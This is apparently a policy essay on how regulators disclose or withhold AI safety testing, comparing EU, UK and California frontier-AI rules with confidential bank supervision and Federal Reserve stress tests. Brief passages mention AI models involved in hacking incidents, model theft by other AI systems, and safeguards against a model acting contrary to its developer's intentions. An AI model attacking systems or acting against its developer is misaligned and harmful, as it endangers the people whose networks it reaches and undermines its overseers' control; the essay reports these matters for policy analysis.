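The European Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after developers became subject to them. During that year, the AI Office held private talks with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and expects to hold more of them. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall a model.

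In May, before the powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The companies were more forthcoming about accidents. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public. Public disclosure soon followed in both cases, so the confidential reports did not replace it.

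In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving AI models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a lawyers' commentary, the Commission asked these 30 or so companies about copyright after they failed to publish summaries of their training data. It sent separate questions about safety and security to developers it has not named, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models.

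Some details have come out anyway. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reported that the safety questions covered protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, what companies do with evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The headline of cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, but etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission would not discuss details or particular model versions. In October, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies.

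The Commission has thus disclosed that it is investigating, and under which law, but has not named the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request for information as only a preliminary step, and naming a company at this stage could damage it before anyone has found a violation. That argument gets weaker once the Commission reaches a conclusion. The first test of the system's openness will be how much the Commission publishes when it closes a case, particularly one that ends without a fine.

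Businesses that build products on another developer's model also have the right to complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. This right would be of little use if they could not read the rules.

### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers. A minister told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ministers also claim that its findings lead to tangible changes before models are released, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which model changed and how.

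AISI decides case by case what to publish. In May 2024, it released results for five leading models without naming them. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026, AISI described how well Mythos could attack simulated computer networks. It has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, for other researchers to use. AISI keeps the details of its more sensitive tests confidential, partly to prevent developers from preparing for them. No statute requires it to publish any of its results.

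No statute requires a company to give AISI access. In 2024, a committee of MPs asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and to report its justification. The responsible department did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models that companies had promised to provide. AISI tested Mythos when the Commission could not, so a voluntary arrangement can work better than a law whose powers have not started. But voluntary access can also end at someone else's request, as the White House's reported intervention with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. Relying on companies' goodwill also gives AISI some incentive to be tactful about what it publishes, though there is no public evidence that it has suppressed a result for that reason.

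Two parliamentary committees concluded this autumn that goodwill was not enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for an independent oversight body with statutory powers, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.

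The committee wants to divide that job in three. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session.

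They also argued that companies, citizens and Parliament should be able to find out who sets the limits, what evidence the decision rests on, how to challenge it and who steps in when a company exceeds the limits. That would make the duties and most of the procedure public. It would not oblige AISI to release its test questions, although the demand to see the evidence could cause disputes if the evidence is a confidential test.

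The government has so far endorsed only some of this. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four safeguards to another group of MPs. They include requiring developers to be open about risks and report incidents, and having independent experts assess companies' risk management. He wants other countries to adopt the safeguards in a "Manchester compact" at next year's G20 summit, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that AISI is expected to publish proposed international technical standards. If it does, Britain could have public testing standards before any law requires anyone to meet them.

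### When companies write the standard

A public law may tell people very little about how safe a model has to be if it lets companies write the criteria. This is a serious objection to SB 53. California legislative staff noted in an analysis for the State Assembly that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

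OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows how much a published threshold can leave open to interpretation. OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity, which requires extra safeguards before release, if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

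The result depends heavily on how one reads "reasonably hardened". The phrase could describe a small firm's server with up-to-date software or a bank's network with a security team on duty all night, which is far harder to break into. The same model might reach the High level if testers simulate the small firm's server, but fall short and need no additional safeguards if they simulate the bank's network. OpenAI chooses the test and its leadership makes the final decision, so readers of the framework can't tell from its wording where the threshold is.

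In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The Midas Project could check the release against the framework only because the framework was public, but OpenAI had the advantage of interpreting its own commitment.

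SB 53 may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less, or in looser terms. The ban on materially false statements does little to prevent this, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

The law does set part of the standard, however. OpenAI's 2025 document defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Five months later, California set its own thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and a large developer's framework must now address risks of that size. The company still decides which capabilities might cause such a disaster.

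Defenders of SB 53 can also reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good capability thresholds into law. Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly to do so, and that a law that produces evidence now will allow better rules later. This is a reasonable case for starting with company frameworks, if someone compares them and acts on what they learn. SB 53 makes only limited provision for this. The yearly recommendations it requires address which models and developers the law covers, not the quality of developers' thresholds.

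The EU Code has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Signatories set their own risk tiers, but the AI Office can read their full reasoning and demand changes. The Commons committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, so it wants ministers to decide. OpenAI now says it would prefer democratically accountable standards and independent checks to letting the leading laboratories largely choose their own rules, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative*. TechRadar notes that rich companies can afford expensive compliance more easily than their rivals, so OpenAI's position may be partly self-interested.

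Governments decide separately whether to write a standard and whether to publish it. California publishes standards that companies wrote, while federal officials wrote their own framework and keep it secret. None of these governments has yet published its own threshold for when a model's capabilities are too dangerous for the developer to release it. They have more readily published duties and procedures, as the table shows.

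| Layer | California (New York and Illinois have similar laws) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and thresholds | Public. Companies set capability thresholds in published frameworks, which they may redact | Public. Companies set risk tiers, which the AI Office sees in full and the public in summary | No binding duties specific to frontier models |
| Procedure | Public, including deadlines, penalties and grounds for redaction | Public, including access demands, choice of experts and right of reply | Agreed between AISI and each company |
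| Test methods | Companies choose their tests and decide how much detail to publish | Companies describe their tests to the AI Office. The Commission can hide its own tests from the company | AISI publishes some methods and software but withholds sensitive tests |
| Findings about a company | Public summaries for released models. Reports on internal use and incidents are confidential | Full reports go to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary. The Commission has not named the recipients of its safety questions | AISI chooses which results to publish |
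| Outcomes | Yearly anonymised reports from 2027 | The Commission has announced its first requests for information but no final decisions | Ministers have given the total number of models tested |

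## What do bank regulators publish, and what do they keep confidential?

Bank regulators publish the rules that apply to all banks but keep confidential most of what they conclude about any particular bank. Regulation means writing the general rules, such as how much capital every bank must have. Supervision means examining one bank by reading its internal papers, questioning its managers and judging whether they have its risks under control. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November 2025 speech reprinted by Mondo Visione that regulation provides "the rules of the road", while supervisors make sure banks stay on the road.

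Three federal agencies do most of the bank regulation in the United States: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

### What anyone can read

Congress sets the framework for banking by statute, and federal agencies fill in the details through notice and comment. In March 2026, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC published two proposals to change the capital rules, one mainly for the largest banks, according to their *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2026). Anyone could read the proposed formulas and object to them.

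Many of these rules begin as standards of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres. The committee publishes its standards, but they have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them in its own rules. The standards have three "pillars": minimum capital, supervisors' review of each bank's risks, and disclosure. The third requires banks to publish their capital and risk-weighted assets and describe their main risks, so that investors and large depositors can judge a bank for themselves.

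The Committee was more secretive in its early years. Its first agreement, the Concordat of September 1975, divided responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign offices between the bank's home country and the host country. Officials reportedly kept the text to themselves until the International Monetary Fund printed it in a 1981 study. The reasons for the release are not well documented. The text contained no bank's secrets, so officials had little to protect by hiding it, and the secrecy had probably encouraged a misunderstanding. Some bankers thought the Concordat promised which central bank would rescue a failing foreign office, although it dealt only with supervision. In 1982, the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed, and Italy declined to take responsibility for its Luxembourg subsidiary. The Committee published a revised Concordat in 1983.

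The agencies also publish guidance and most of their instructions to examiners. The Federal Reserve sends "SR letters" to all the banks concerned and posts them online, along with its examination manual. The OCC issues bulletins and a handbook. In April 2026, for example, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) replaced a handbook booklet on how banks should manage the risks of their mathematical models. Banks can read these documents to learn what examiners will look for, and outsiders can use them later to judge whether the examiners did their job.

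But regulators kept some instructions private for a long time. When examiners want a bank to fix a problem, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must address. In August, the OCC (2026) published its manual on these findings for the first time, saying it wanted to make its supervisory standards clearer.

If a bank still does not fix a problem, an agency can issue a formal enforcement order, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice. Federal law generally requires the agency to publish a final order, although it may delay publication if publishing would seriously threaten the bank. Agencies can also use an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding, which they normally keep private. The agency's choice of tool therefore partly determines whether the public learns about a weakness.

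### Checking a bank's capital from outside

Capital is money that a bank does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. The strictest common measure is common equity tier 1, which consists mainly of what shareholders have paid in and the profits the bank has kept. Regulators divide it by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less:

capital ratio = common equity tier 1 ÷ risk-weighted assets

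Imagine a bank with $200 billion in assets and $12 billion in common equity. Its assets might look like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and US Treasury bonds | $84 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgage bonds guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | $20 billion | 20% | $4 billion |
| Business loans | $96 billion | 100% | $96 billion |
| Total | $200 billion | | $100 billion |

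A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%. The published Basel minimum is 4.5%, and a buffer of at least 2.5% brings the total to 7%. This bank therefore needs $7 billion to meet both requirements and has $5 billion to spare. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep operating but must limit dividends and bonuses. The largest American banks need bigger buffers, partly because of their stress test results, and the Federal Reserve publishes each bank's figure.

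An outsider can do this calculation in a few minutes, but the result may be misleading. Suppose the first line consists of $4 billion in cash and $100 billion in bonds, and rising interest rates reduce the bonds' market value by a tenth. If the bank has said it will hold the bonds until they mature, accounting rules let it leave the $10 billion loss out of its capital, and its published ratio stays at 12%. If depositors then withdraw so much money that the bank has to sell the bonds, its capital falls to $2 billion and its ratio to about 2%.

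Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, ten weeks before the bank failed. A careful reader could find the unrealised loss in the notes to the bank's accounts. It is much harder to learn from published figures whether a bank's managers have a workable plan for raising cash, whether the bank has failed its own internal tests, or whether examiners trust its models.

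### What only banks and officials can read

Examiners put their findings in confidential reports and letters. American regulators call this material confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes it as examination records and correspondence protected by the bank examination privilege. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* says it includes ratings, private enforcement actions and even a bank's own internal documents if they discuss supervisory matters.

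A bank cannot publish an examiner's report about itself, because the regulator treats the report as its own property. Examiners who leak a report can face fines or jail, according to the Sun Journal. A request under the Freedom of Information Act is unlikely to succeed, since Exemption 8 specifically covers records of bank examinations. The Act has no such exemption for AI, which may be why officials withholding the White House framework rely on four more general ones.

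Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can raise cash when it needs it) and sensitivity to market risk. Each component gets a score from 1 (best) to 5, and the bank also gets an overall score. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) notes that the agencies grade more than 8,500 institutions with these "highly confidential" ratings. But the agencies publish the criteria, and have invited comments on the first major revision of them since 1996.

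Officials and banks usually give three reasons for this confidentiality. Depositors might panic if they heard that examiners had lowered a bank's rating, and their withdrawals could cause a bank to fail that would otherwise have recovered. Managers may speak more openly to an examiner who will not repeat what they say. Examiners also see commercially sensitive information about a bank's customers, trading positions and computer security.

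### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's failure on 10 March 2023 is an unusually good test of these reasons because the Federal Reserve later released much of its confidential record on the bank. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It took in large deposits when interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. The FDIC estimated that the failure cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

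The table draws on the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review and the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

| Date | What officials found or did in private |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity 1 and its management 2 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about its planning for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
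| June 2022 | Identified its parent as having some of the highest unrealised losses and put it on a watch list |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's overall and management ratings to 3, and its liquidity rating to 2 |
| November 2022 | Told the bank that its interest rate models were unreliable |
| February 2023 | Told the Federal Reserve's governors that unrealised losses had reached 110% of capital in the third quarter of 2022 |

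The public knew some of the most important facts. The bank's assets had grown from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion in four years, the great majority of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it reported its rising unrealised losses. The public did not know that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. It also did not know that the bank had repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a cash shortage, or that managers had responded partly by switching to less cautious assumptions.

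Officials knew all this and still acted slowly. They postponed the 2021 ratings by six months to better understand the root causes of the problems, according to the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB 2021 Supervisory Ratings Letter* (2023), which they sent in August 2022 and released the following spring. A further letter to the bank's chief executive, the Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), postponed the next ratings to early 2023. Officials also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding about the bank's management, and the released draft is dated the day the bank failed.

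Publishing the ratings would not necessarily have warned anyone. When the bank collapsed, its liquidity rating was still 2, which means satisfactory, and the rating scale defines a bank with an overall rating of 3 as unlikely to fail. The inspector general concluded that these ratings did not match the bank's condition. A depositor who saw them might have felt safer than one who read the bank's accounts carefully. The examiners' written findings would have been more informative than the ratings, since by May 2022 they had told the bank that its risk management programme was "not effective".

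### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The fear of runs is well founded. On 8 March, the bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise more than $2 billion in capital. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and had requested another $100 billion by the following morning. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. If that announcement could set off a run, news that examiners considered the board ineffective might have set one off months earlier.

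But secrecy only postpones a run if the bank remains weak, so its value depends on what officials and managers do with the extra time. They had seven months between the downgrade and the failure, but confidential supervision did not make the bank use that time well, and its condition got worse. An earlier announcement might have forced the bank to raise capital while investors were still willing to supply it, or it might have destroyed the bank in 2022. We can't tell from the record which would have happened.

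There is less evidence on whether confidentiality encourages candour. One director told examiners in 2022 that controls always lag behind growth, which the director might have hesitated to say in public. But confidentiality did not stop managers from changing assumptions in ways that hid the bank's risks, nor did it make the examiners especially blunt. In the August 2022 letter, they noted that the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds offset some of the dangers of its rapid growth, even though falling bond prices had become one of its main problems.

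Commercial secrecy justifies withholding particular facts, such as how a bank protects its network, but it hardly explains why a rating must be secret. Regulators do not always guard sensitive facts well. In April 2025, the OCC told Congress that an intruder had accessed its email, including highly sensitive information about banks' finances, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC said in *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) that examiners could inspect the most sensitive material, such as network diagrams, at the bank without copying it to government systems. They also promised to tell banks about breaches of supervisory information within 72 hours. A binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report their own serious breaches, but nobody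 can enforce the regulators' promise, as Pape (2026) pointed out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*.

Secrecy can also distort officials' other decisions. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. After discussing the downgrade, senior officials considered removing him from the board but decided against it, partly because his departure might have revealed confidential information and signalled that the bank was in trouble. The inspector general found no sign that he had influenced supervision but said his position created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

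The fear of runs is also largely specific to banks. Customers who hear that an AI model did badly in a safety test may choose another model, but they cannot make its developer insolvent overnight by all asking for their money back. Protecting candour and commercial secrets is more relevant to AI, so the weaker evidence for those two reasons for confidentiality matters more there.

### What disclosure after the failure revealed

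Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve published its review and 25 documents, including examination reports going back to 2016. Publishing them could no longer cause a run on the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* explained that the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality.

The documents revealed as much about the regulator as about the bank, including supervisory problems that outsiders could not have found by reading the published rules. Barr, who led the review, wrote in its cover letter that supervisors had failed "to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023). Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one, although no formal policy required this. Planned hours for supervising the bank fell by more than 40%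 between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing rapidly.

Reviews after the 2008 financial crisis had already identified some of these lessons. An internal Federal Reserve study found that supervisors had noticed deficiencies without always demanding swift correction. An outside review for the New York Federal Reserve criticised delays caused by seeking consensus. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that both reviews were never completed and had circulated mostly inside the central bank, although they influenced how it supervised the very largest banks. It released the internal study, a draft from April 2010, along with the Silicon Valley Bank papers. Publication in 2010 would have let Congress and others ask whether officials had extended the lessons to smaller banks, though it would not have guaranteed better supervision.

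In the 2023 review, the Federal Reserve was investigating itself, although it used staff who had not supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warned that they had worked quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. A witness with ties to the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the disclosures were "both selective and incomplete". He said he was speaking for himself, but large banks have an interest in criticism of their supervisors. His objection is still serious because the Federal Reserve decided which documents to release.

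The review's most contested claim was that less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed to the failure. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* described this conclusion as among the most interesting and also the "most nebulous". To test it, an outsider would need to compare how examiners treated similar banks before and after the change, but examination reports remain confidential.

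Some disclosure did not depend on what the Federal Reserve chose to release. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires the supervising agency's inspector general to examine how the agency oversaw the bank. The inspector general's report on Silicon Valley Bank disclosed that officials had considered removing the bank's chief executive from the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

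### Who may share the secrets now

In 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed relaxing the confidentiality rules, mainly for the benefit of banks and their business partners. The FDIC published its proposal in June and the OCC in August. At the time, a bank generally needed permission to show supervisory information to outsiders, so someone negotiating to buy a bank might not know about a serious criticism from its examiners.

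Under the OCC's proposal, banks could share confidential supervisory information without prior approval with affiliates, certain service providers, incoming senior executives, up to three possible merger partners and those partners' advisers, and some trade associations. Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules* explains that the proposals rely on confidentiality agreements and other safeguards, and would still keep the information from the public. The OCC would also delete references to criminal prosecution for unauthorised disclosure. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the agency doubts the criminal statute applies in many cases and hopes to reduce "unnecessary chilling effects".

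OCC's *Bulletin 2026-37* (2026) mentions another aim, "the transparency necessary to hold the agency accountable". The proposal does less to achieve this. It would speed up freedom-of-information requests and end the heightened protection of supervisory information after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Historians would benefit, but a researcher who wanted to know in 2026 how examiners dealt with a bank in 2025 would have to wait until about 2050. Senator Bill Hagerty urged regulators to let banks show the information to members of Congress in confidence, which would provide a quicker form of accountability. The public could comment on the OCC's proposal until 5 October.

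Officials were changing the content of supervision at the same time. In August, the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards "material financial risks" (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The proposed revision of CAMELS would reduce the weight of the management score. A supporter quoted in American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* said the score had too much influence. Barr had opposed such a change and described the Federal Reserve's new ratings for large banks as "tantamount to grade inflation".

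Both sides can find support in the Silicon Valley Bank papers. The bank's one overall downgrade was for poor management, which supports Barr's position. But the inspector general also found that examiners focused so much on risk management processes that they neglected the bank's bond losses. Outsiders can have this argument only because one bank's file is public. They can read and criticise the new criteria, but without the ratings they won't be able to tell whether grades rise because banks have improved or because examiners have become more lenient.

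Banks know their own ratings and can appeal important findings through a published procedure. The OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) proposes making that procedure more independent. The White House framework has no published appeal procedure for developers.

### A public framework for banks' use of AI

On 4 November 2026, three months after the White House decided not to publish its framework for frontier models, the OCC published a framework for examining how banks use AI. OCC Bulletin 2026-54 is titled "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework", using the Trump administration's new official term for artificial intelligence. The bulletin mainly covers generative AI and "agents", AI systems that can take actions such as making payments.

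The framework has 16 components, ranging from what a bank may use a system for to how it would recover if the system failed. It sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers based on the damage a system could do rather than how advanced it is. Tier 4 is for tools under full human control that have no access to customer or financial data, while Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The National Law Review repeats the OCC's example that a simple program with authority to start transactions might pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

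The OCC gives the document almost no legal force. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), it is a resource for examiners, "not a source of enforceable standards", and creates no new requirements. The OCC told examiners that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. Most of the wording is also permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

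Banks are still unlikely to ignore the framework. Examiners may refer to it when they assess a bank under existing standards, and all three law firms' commentaries advise banks to prepare for that. Mayer Brown adds that AI companies selling to banks should read it too, because banks may have to answer examiners' questions about the companies' products. The framework could therefore influence banks without binding them, much as critics expect the White House framework to influence AI developers.

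The two documents have different purposes, and the OCC's contains no classified tests of hacking ability. But banks can learn from it what officials will look at and how they will think about risk, while the examiner's conclusions about each bank stay confidential. The OCC calls it a "living document" and expects to revise it, so the agency evidently did not see fast-changing technology as a reason to wait or to keep its approach private.

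## Does publishing the test let firms pass it without being safe?

Publishing a test can let firms pass it without becoming safer, because every test has errors and a firm that can see them can exploit them. But publication also lets outsiders find the errors and press the regulator to fix them. The Federal Reserve has had to weigh both effects in its annual stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. For years it published each bank's results but not the full formulas. In October 2025, after banking groups sued, it published the formulas too.

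### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The test begins with a scenario, a set of invented figures for the economy over the next few years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock", a sudden change in the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities.

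Staff put the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 models. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) divides them into four groups. Credit risk models estimate losses on loans, and market risk models estimate losses on securities and trading. Net revenue models estimate income and expenses, and aggregation models combine these estimates into a projected capital ratio. Many of the models use regressions, which are formulas fitted to past data. One might estimate how many more borrowers default when unemployment rises by one percentage point. The projection covers nine quarters and assumes the bank's balance sheet stays the same, so a bank can't pass by promising to stop lending.

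The lowest ratio in the projection determines the bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of the 4.5% minimum:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The dividends count as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be less than 2.5%. Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in its worst quarter, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, so it needs 8% in total, before any surcharge for the largest banks. If a more lenient model put the low point at 10%, the buffer would be only 2.5%. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would then need $10 billion less capital.

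Unlike examiners' ratings, each bank's stress test results are public. That practice dates from the first test, in 2009, when investors could not tell which banks were sound and assumed the worst. Officials tested 19 institutions and told 10 to raise $75 billion in total. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that bank shares recovered after the announcement and that nine of the ten raised private capital within six months. Publishing the shortfalls did not cause a run, though the government had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it.

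The Federal Reserve was more cautious about its models. It published its approach to designing scenarios in 2013, and in 2019 it began disclosing more about the models, including their structure and most important variables. It did not publish the full equations with their coefficients, which determine how much each variable counts. A bank could therefore learn that unemployment affected its projected credit card losses but could not calculate its own result exactly.

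Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His best evidence is the "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These were cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress-test scenario. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little protection, because they would have been far too expensive to renew once a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode shows that banks will exploit whatever they can predict, and that keeping the full models secret at the time did not stop them.

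### A worked example with two assets

A hypothetical regulator requires capital equal to the loss its model estimates for a crisis. For every $100 invested, the model estimates a loss of $4 on asset A and $12 on asset B, but each would actually lose $8.

| How a bank invests $100 | Capital required | Actual loss | Capital left after the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in A, half in B | $8 | $8 | $0 |
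| All in A | $4 | $8 | −$4 |
| All in B | $12 | $8 | $4 |

A bank that doesn't know the model and splits its money evenly has exactly enough capital, because the two errors cancel out. A bank that knows the model can buy only A and hold half as much capital. It passes the test, but in a crisis its losses exceed its capital by $4. If every bank does the same, they all fail in the same crisis.

Keeping the model secret does not correct either error, and banks may work it out anyway. Suppose one bank has 60% of its money in A and must hold $7.20, while another has 40% in A and must hold $8.80. Anyone who knows both portfolios and both requirements can solve two equations to recover the estimates of $4 and $12. The Federal Reserve's real models are much more complicated, but banks seem to learn from published results. Bräuning and Fillat (2019), in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities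 Among Large US Banks*, found that banks with poor results tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks that had done well. The portfolios also became more diversified, so this was not necessarily gaming, but it made the big banks more alike.

Publication could solve the problem altogether. A researcher who sees the estimate of $4 might compare it with losses in earlier crises and show that it should be $8. If someone else shows the same for B, the regulator can set both estimates at $8. Every combination of A and B then requires $8 of capital, so a bank gains nothing from knowing the formula.

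But outsiders may not report both errors. Banks that own B have a strong incentive to prove that $12 is too high, while banks that own A benefit from staying quiet. If the regulator corrects only B, the estimates become $4 and $8. The bank with an even split must then hold $6 against a loss of $8, so an accurate correction has made it less safe. Barr calls this a "one-way ratchet", because each round of comments can lower the requirements but few commenters will ask to raise them. Publication is much more likely to improve a test if people other than the regulated firms have the data, skill and money to examine it.

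### The Federal Reserve opens its models

In December 2024, banking trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish drafts of its stress test models and scenarios for comment. Since 2020, the test results had directly set each bank's capital buffer, so the formulas affected banks much as a written rule would. Just before the suit, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would seek comment on both the models and the scenarios. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, later complained that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

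On 24 October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its stress-test models, its rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. It also put the models' equations, variables and coefficients on its website. According to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025), the documents would cover each model's limitations and the alternatives staff had considered, which especially helps anyone looking for mistakes. The proposal would require the Federal Reserve to repeat this process every year and to answer substantive comments before materially changing a model.

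The Federal Reserve expected publication to bring better feedback from academics and analysts, more confidence in the fairness of the test and more predictable requirements for banks. It also acknowledged that banks could more easily arrange their assets to reduce their requirements, and that they might rely on its models instead of developing their own. If all banks used the same model, they could all miss the same risk. The Federal Reserve concluded that the benefits justified the drawbacks, but it did not estimate how much capital the banking system might lose if banks gamed the test.

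It did propose using each bank's balance sheet from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that banks could not rearrange their assets after seeing the new scenarios. It also proposed choosing the date for the global market shock from a full year instead of five months, which would make it harder for banks to look safer only on the chosen day. With the earlier balance sheet date, staff would be using figures that are three months older. The change would also do little to stop a bank from using the published formulas to choose its assets for the following year.

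Barr voted against the proposals and made ten objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Several concern disclosure itself, including gaming, the one-way ratchet and the risk that banks would hold less spare capital once they could predict their requirements.

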